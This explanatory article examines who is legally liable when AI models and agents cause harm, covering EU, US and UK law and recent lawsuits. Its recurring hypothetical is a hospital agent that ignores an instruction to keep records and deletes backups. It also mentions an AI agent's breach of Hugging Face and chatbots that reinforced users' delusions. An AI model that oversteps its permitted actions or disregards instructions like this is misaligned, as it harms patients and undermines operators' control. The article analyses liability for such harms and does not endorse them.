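The injured patient in the hospital example can seek compensation even if every firm kept all its published safety commitments. In the EU, the software firm and the developer may each owe the full amount. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and courts have rarely had to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the firm that built a product on it.

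### Who made the defective product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies from December 9, 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

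Under the Directive, a firm is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on it. A firm that only renames another firm's model therefore probably becomes a manufacturer, though it probably does not become the model's provider under the AI Act.

In the Belgian version of the hospital example, the software firm is the agent's manufacturer. The developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. A component can be intangible, including a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The developer therefore could not easily escape liability by arguing that it only answered requests through an API.

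| Cause of the deletion | Software firm | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored a clear instruction to keep the records | Liable as the agent's manufacturer | Liable if the model was defective |
| The software firm let the agent delete backups without anyone's approval | Liable | Probably not liable, if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design |
| The software firm's fine-tuning made the model less careful | Liable | Unclear; it may depend on whether the developer agreed to the fine-tuning |

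If both firms are liable, the patient can recover the whole sum from either. Suppose a court awards €2 million and the software firm can pay only €500,000. The developer would have to pay the other €1.5 million and could then try to recover some of it from the software firm. The doctor's decision to prescribe without an allergy record would not reduce what the firms owe the patient.

No contract can limit this liability towards the patient, but an indemnity may still move the cost from one firm to the other. The Directive expressly upholds one such arrangement, in which a product's manufacturer gives up its right to recover from a small company that supplied the software. It has no equivalent provision for large suppliers, so national law decides whether a frontier developer can protect itself in the same way.

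Evidence may matter as much as these rules. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence they hold, and it presumes a defect if they refuse. A developer with a zero data retention agreement would not be refusing, because it has no logs to disclose. But it must prove any defence it relies on, and without logs it may be unable to show that the agent's design was at fault. A court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

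Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The hospital could not claim for its 40,000 records, and a bank could not claim for money that its agent sent to an attacker. Both would have to rely on their contracts or on other national law.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for the exemption. Even if it does, a firm that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for the product, including any defect in the model.

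Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new Directive, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. According to DataGuidance, an upgrade that results from an AI system's continuous learning can also count as such a change. A software firm that next year puts a new model into an agent it released in 2025 may therefore bring that agent under the new Directive.

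### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

A firm becomes a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions, neither of which refers to compute. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

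The words "outside the manufacturer's control" could matter a great deal for AI models. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer through its own API has clearly consented, so it could not escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. Moonshot says it authorised Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5, so it might remain liable for some defects in Composer 2. It is less clear whether an open licence that lets anyone modify the weights also counts as consent. If it does, the rule on modifiers would rarely apply to open models.

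Hacker and Holweg argue for a one-to-one match between the two EU laws, so that a firm that becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. They reason that a modified model's output depends on both firms, and that the modifier's influence grows the more it changes the model. In their view, the original developer generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how another firm applies the model unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. Small firms that modify models would remain fully liable.

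The match has practical appeal because a modifier could answer both legal questions with one assessment, and the firm that has to document a change would also have to defend it in court. Whether the results are sensible depends on the test used to determine who is a new provider.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the European Commission's one-third threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A modifier uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under that threshold, to turn the model into a counselling assistant, and sells it under its own name to companies that make mental health apps. The training data leaves out important warning signs, a failure Hacker and Holweg use as an example, and the assistant gives a suicidal user harmful advice.

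Under the Commission's test, this modifier is normally not a provider. If liability followed the same test, the injured user could sue the app company and perhaps the original developer, but not the modifier, which introduced the defect. The modifier would reach the test's threshold with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training, about 5% more, though the extra training would not necessarily make the assistant more dangerous.

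The Directive as written would probably avoid this result. The Commission's threshold comes from non-binding guidelines about who is a provider, so a court is unlikely to use it as a test of product safety. The court would instead ask whether the developer had foreseen the change and whether the change had increased the risk. The modifier also developed the assistant and put its own name on the product, which may make it a manufacturer even without a rule on modification.

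Hacker and Holweg's test would also cover the modifier because it includes new risks as well as compute. Their match therefore works if the EU also adopts their test, but it would leave a serious gap if courts used the Commission's one-third threshold. Even then, the Commission and a national court could disagree about the same firm.

### Claims in American courts

An injured American usually sues under state law, often for both negligence and a defective product. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A software firm that deploys a model might have been careless in letting an agent delete backups, and the model's developer might have been careless in releasing a model it knew ignored instructions. A company's published safety framework can be evidence of what reasonable care required, but it does not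 settle the question.

A product liability claim concerns a product's design or warnings. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. If it is, the maker of a component is generally liable when the component itself is defective, or when the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A developer that only offers an API is therefore less likely to be liable than one whose engineers helped build the hospital agent.

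A federal court in Florida considered this rule in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component. The judge found that she had plausibly alleged that Google substantially helped integrate its models into the app, which Google denied. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how to divide responsibility. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) listed Character.AI's bankruptcy among the week's news in October. People with claims against a bankrupt app company might recover nothing unless they can also sue another company that is able to pay.

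A partner can also be sued for its role in approving a release. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions, and that Microsoft had approved the release of the model, GPT-4o, knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If that argument succeeds, a partner could become liable by taking part in joint reviews like those of the two companies' Deployment Safety Board. Companies might then avoid reviewing each other's models, which would be bad for safety.

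Unlike an injured patient, a bank that loses only money would mostly depend on its contracts, because American courts generally do not allow negligence or product liability claims for purely financial losses.

### Proposals for strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is responsible for any injuries it causes. The idea gained support after the summer's incidents with AI agents. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. He argues that American courts could apply an existing doctrine for ultrahazardous activities, because nobody can fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

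The doctrine would have an obvious defendant in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had both trained and run the agent. For the hospital agent, a court would have to decide whether the dangerous activity was training the model or running it. The comparison with a tiger suggests it was running the model, since a tiger's owner is liable rather than its breeder. The software firm would then be strictly liable, which is probably not what most supporters of the doctrine have in mind.

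Several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for "the makers and users" of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such a law could cover many deploying firms that California's SB 53 leaves out, depending on how it defined a user.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. To illustrate the last objection, suppose a software firm pays a developer $300,000 a year for the model in its hospital agent, and the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $40 million in harm. If the developer is liable for all of that harm, its expected cost is $400,000 a year, more than the firm pays. The developer could raise its price or demand control over the agent's design. It could also stop supplying the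 firm and sell a hospital agent itself, which would let it manage the risk and keep all of the product's revenue.

This is a serious objection to making developers liable for everything that happens in other firms' products, but a much weaker objection to a narrower rule. If a developer had a defence for defects caused by the product's design, as the EU Directive allows, it would have less reason to take over its customers' products. It would still have to pay when the model itself was defective.

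Liability also comes too late to replace safety rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. He is right, because a damages award cannot undo a large cyberattack, and a start-up may be unable to pay it.

### When a safety statement becomes enforceable

Consumer protection law can make a voluntary safety statement enforceable without a new AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead them.

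In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law.

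On October 14 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, contrasted this conduct with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is safe. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for younger users and that no system can be perfect.

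The eight states suing OpenAI rely on state consumer protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the allegations cover "cyberhacking agents" as well as conversations with children. In November, California also sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The possible cost is large. The October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

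A specific promise is easier to enforce than a general one. A company could defend the word "safe" as a matter of opinion. If it said that it withholds any model above a named threshold until safeguards are in place, and its records showed that it had released one without them, its statement would be much harder to defend. The greater risk of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, as SB 53 also does.

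### Repeating another firm's safety claims

OpenAI both trains and sells ChatGPT, so these suits do not address whether a deploying firm is liable for repeating a developer's claims. No court appears to have decided that question for an AI model. But under ordinary advertising principles, a firm is responsible for the claims it uses to sell its own product, wherever it found them.

Whether the software firm has adopted the developer's safety claims would depend on its wording. If it tells hospitals that "our agent refuses dangerous commands", it has made the claim its own. If it writes that the developer reported a certain refusal rate in tests, the claim is narrower, but a hospital could still reasonably assume that the rate applies to the agent on sale. A link to the developer's safety report, with no further comment, is the least likely to count as adopting the report's claims.

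A deploying firm can also mislead customers by repeating a claim that was true when the developer made it. The developer may have measured refusals with its own filters running, while the deploying firm later switched some of them off or fine-tuned the model. The deploying firm should check that a claim describes its own version before repeating it. GitHub took a better approach by warning customers that Kimi K2.7 Code may be less aligned than other models in Copilot, a difference they could not easily discover themselves.

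A German court took a similar view of AI outputs in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Google had also trained the model, so the case is only an analogy. But the court's reasoning depends on who presented the answers to the public, so it would apply equally to a search company that used another firm's model.

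### Britain's unsettled rules

According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI under English law. Where no contract applies, it expects negligence to be the main framework. The duties of developers, firms that build applications and professionals who use them would depend heavily on the facts.

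Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sees that reliance on contract as part of the problem. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deploying firms, which often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. That is usually the developer when the model is defective, but it is the software firm when an agent has unrestricted access to a hospital's backups.

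In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Its broader proposals include a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework with remedies for the people affected, and criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm. The committee also asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together. A duty on developers would make it clearer than negligence law does whom injured people can claim against, but the software firm's share of liability would still need a separate rule.

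The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting on product liability until January 14, 2027 (Law Commission, *Product liability*). Until Parliament changes the law, a patient injured in a British hospital would not have the rights that the new Directive gives a patient in Belgium.
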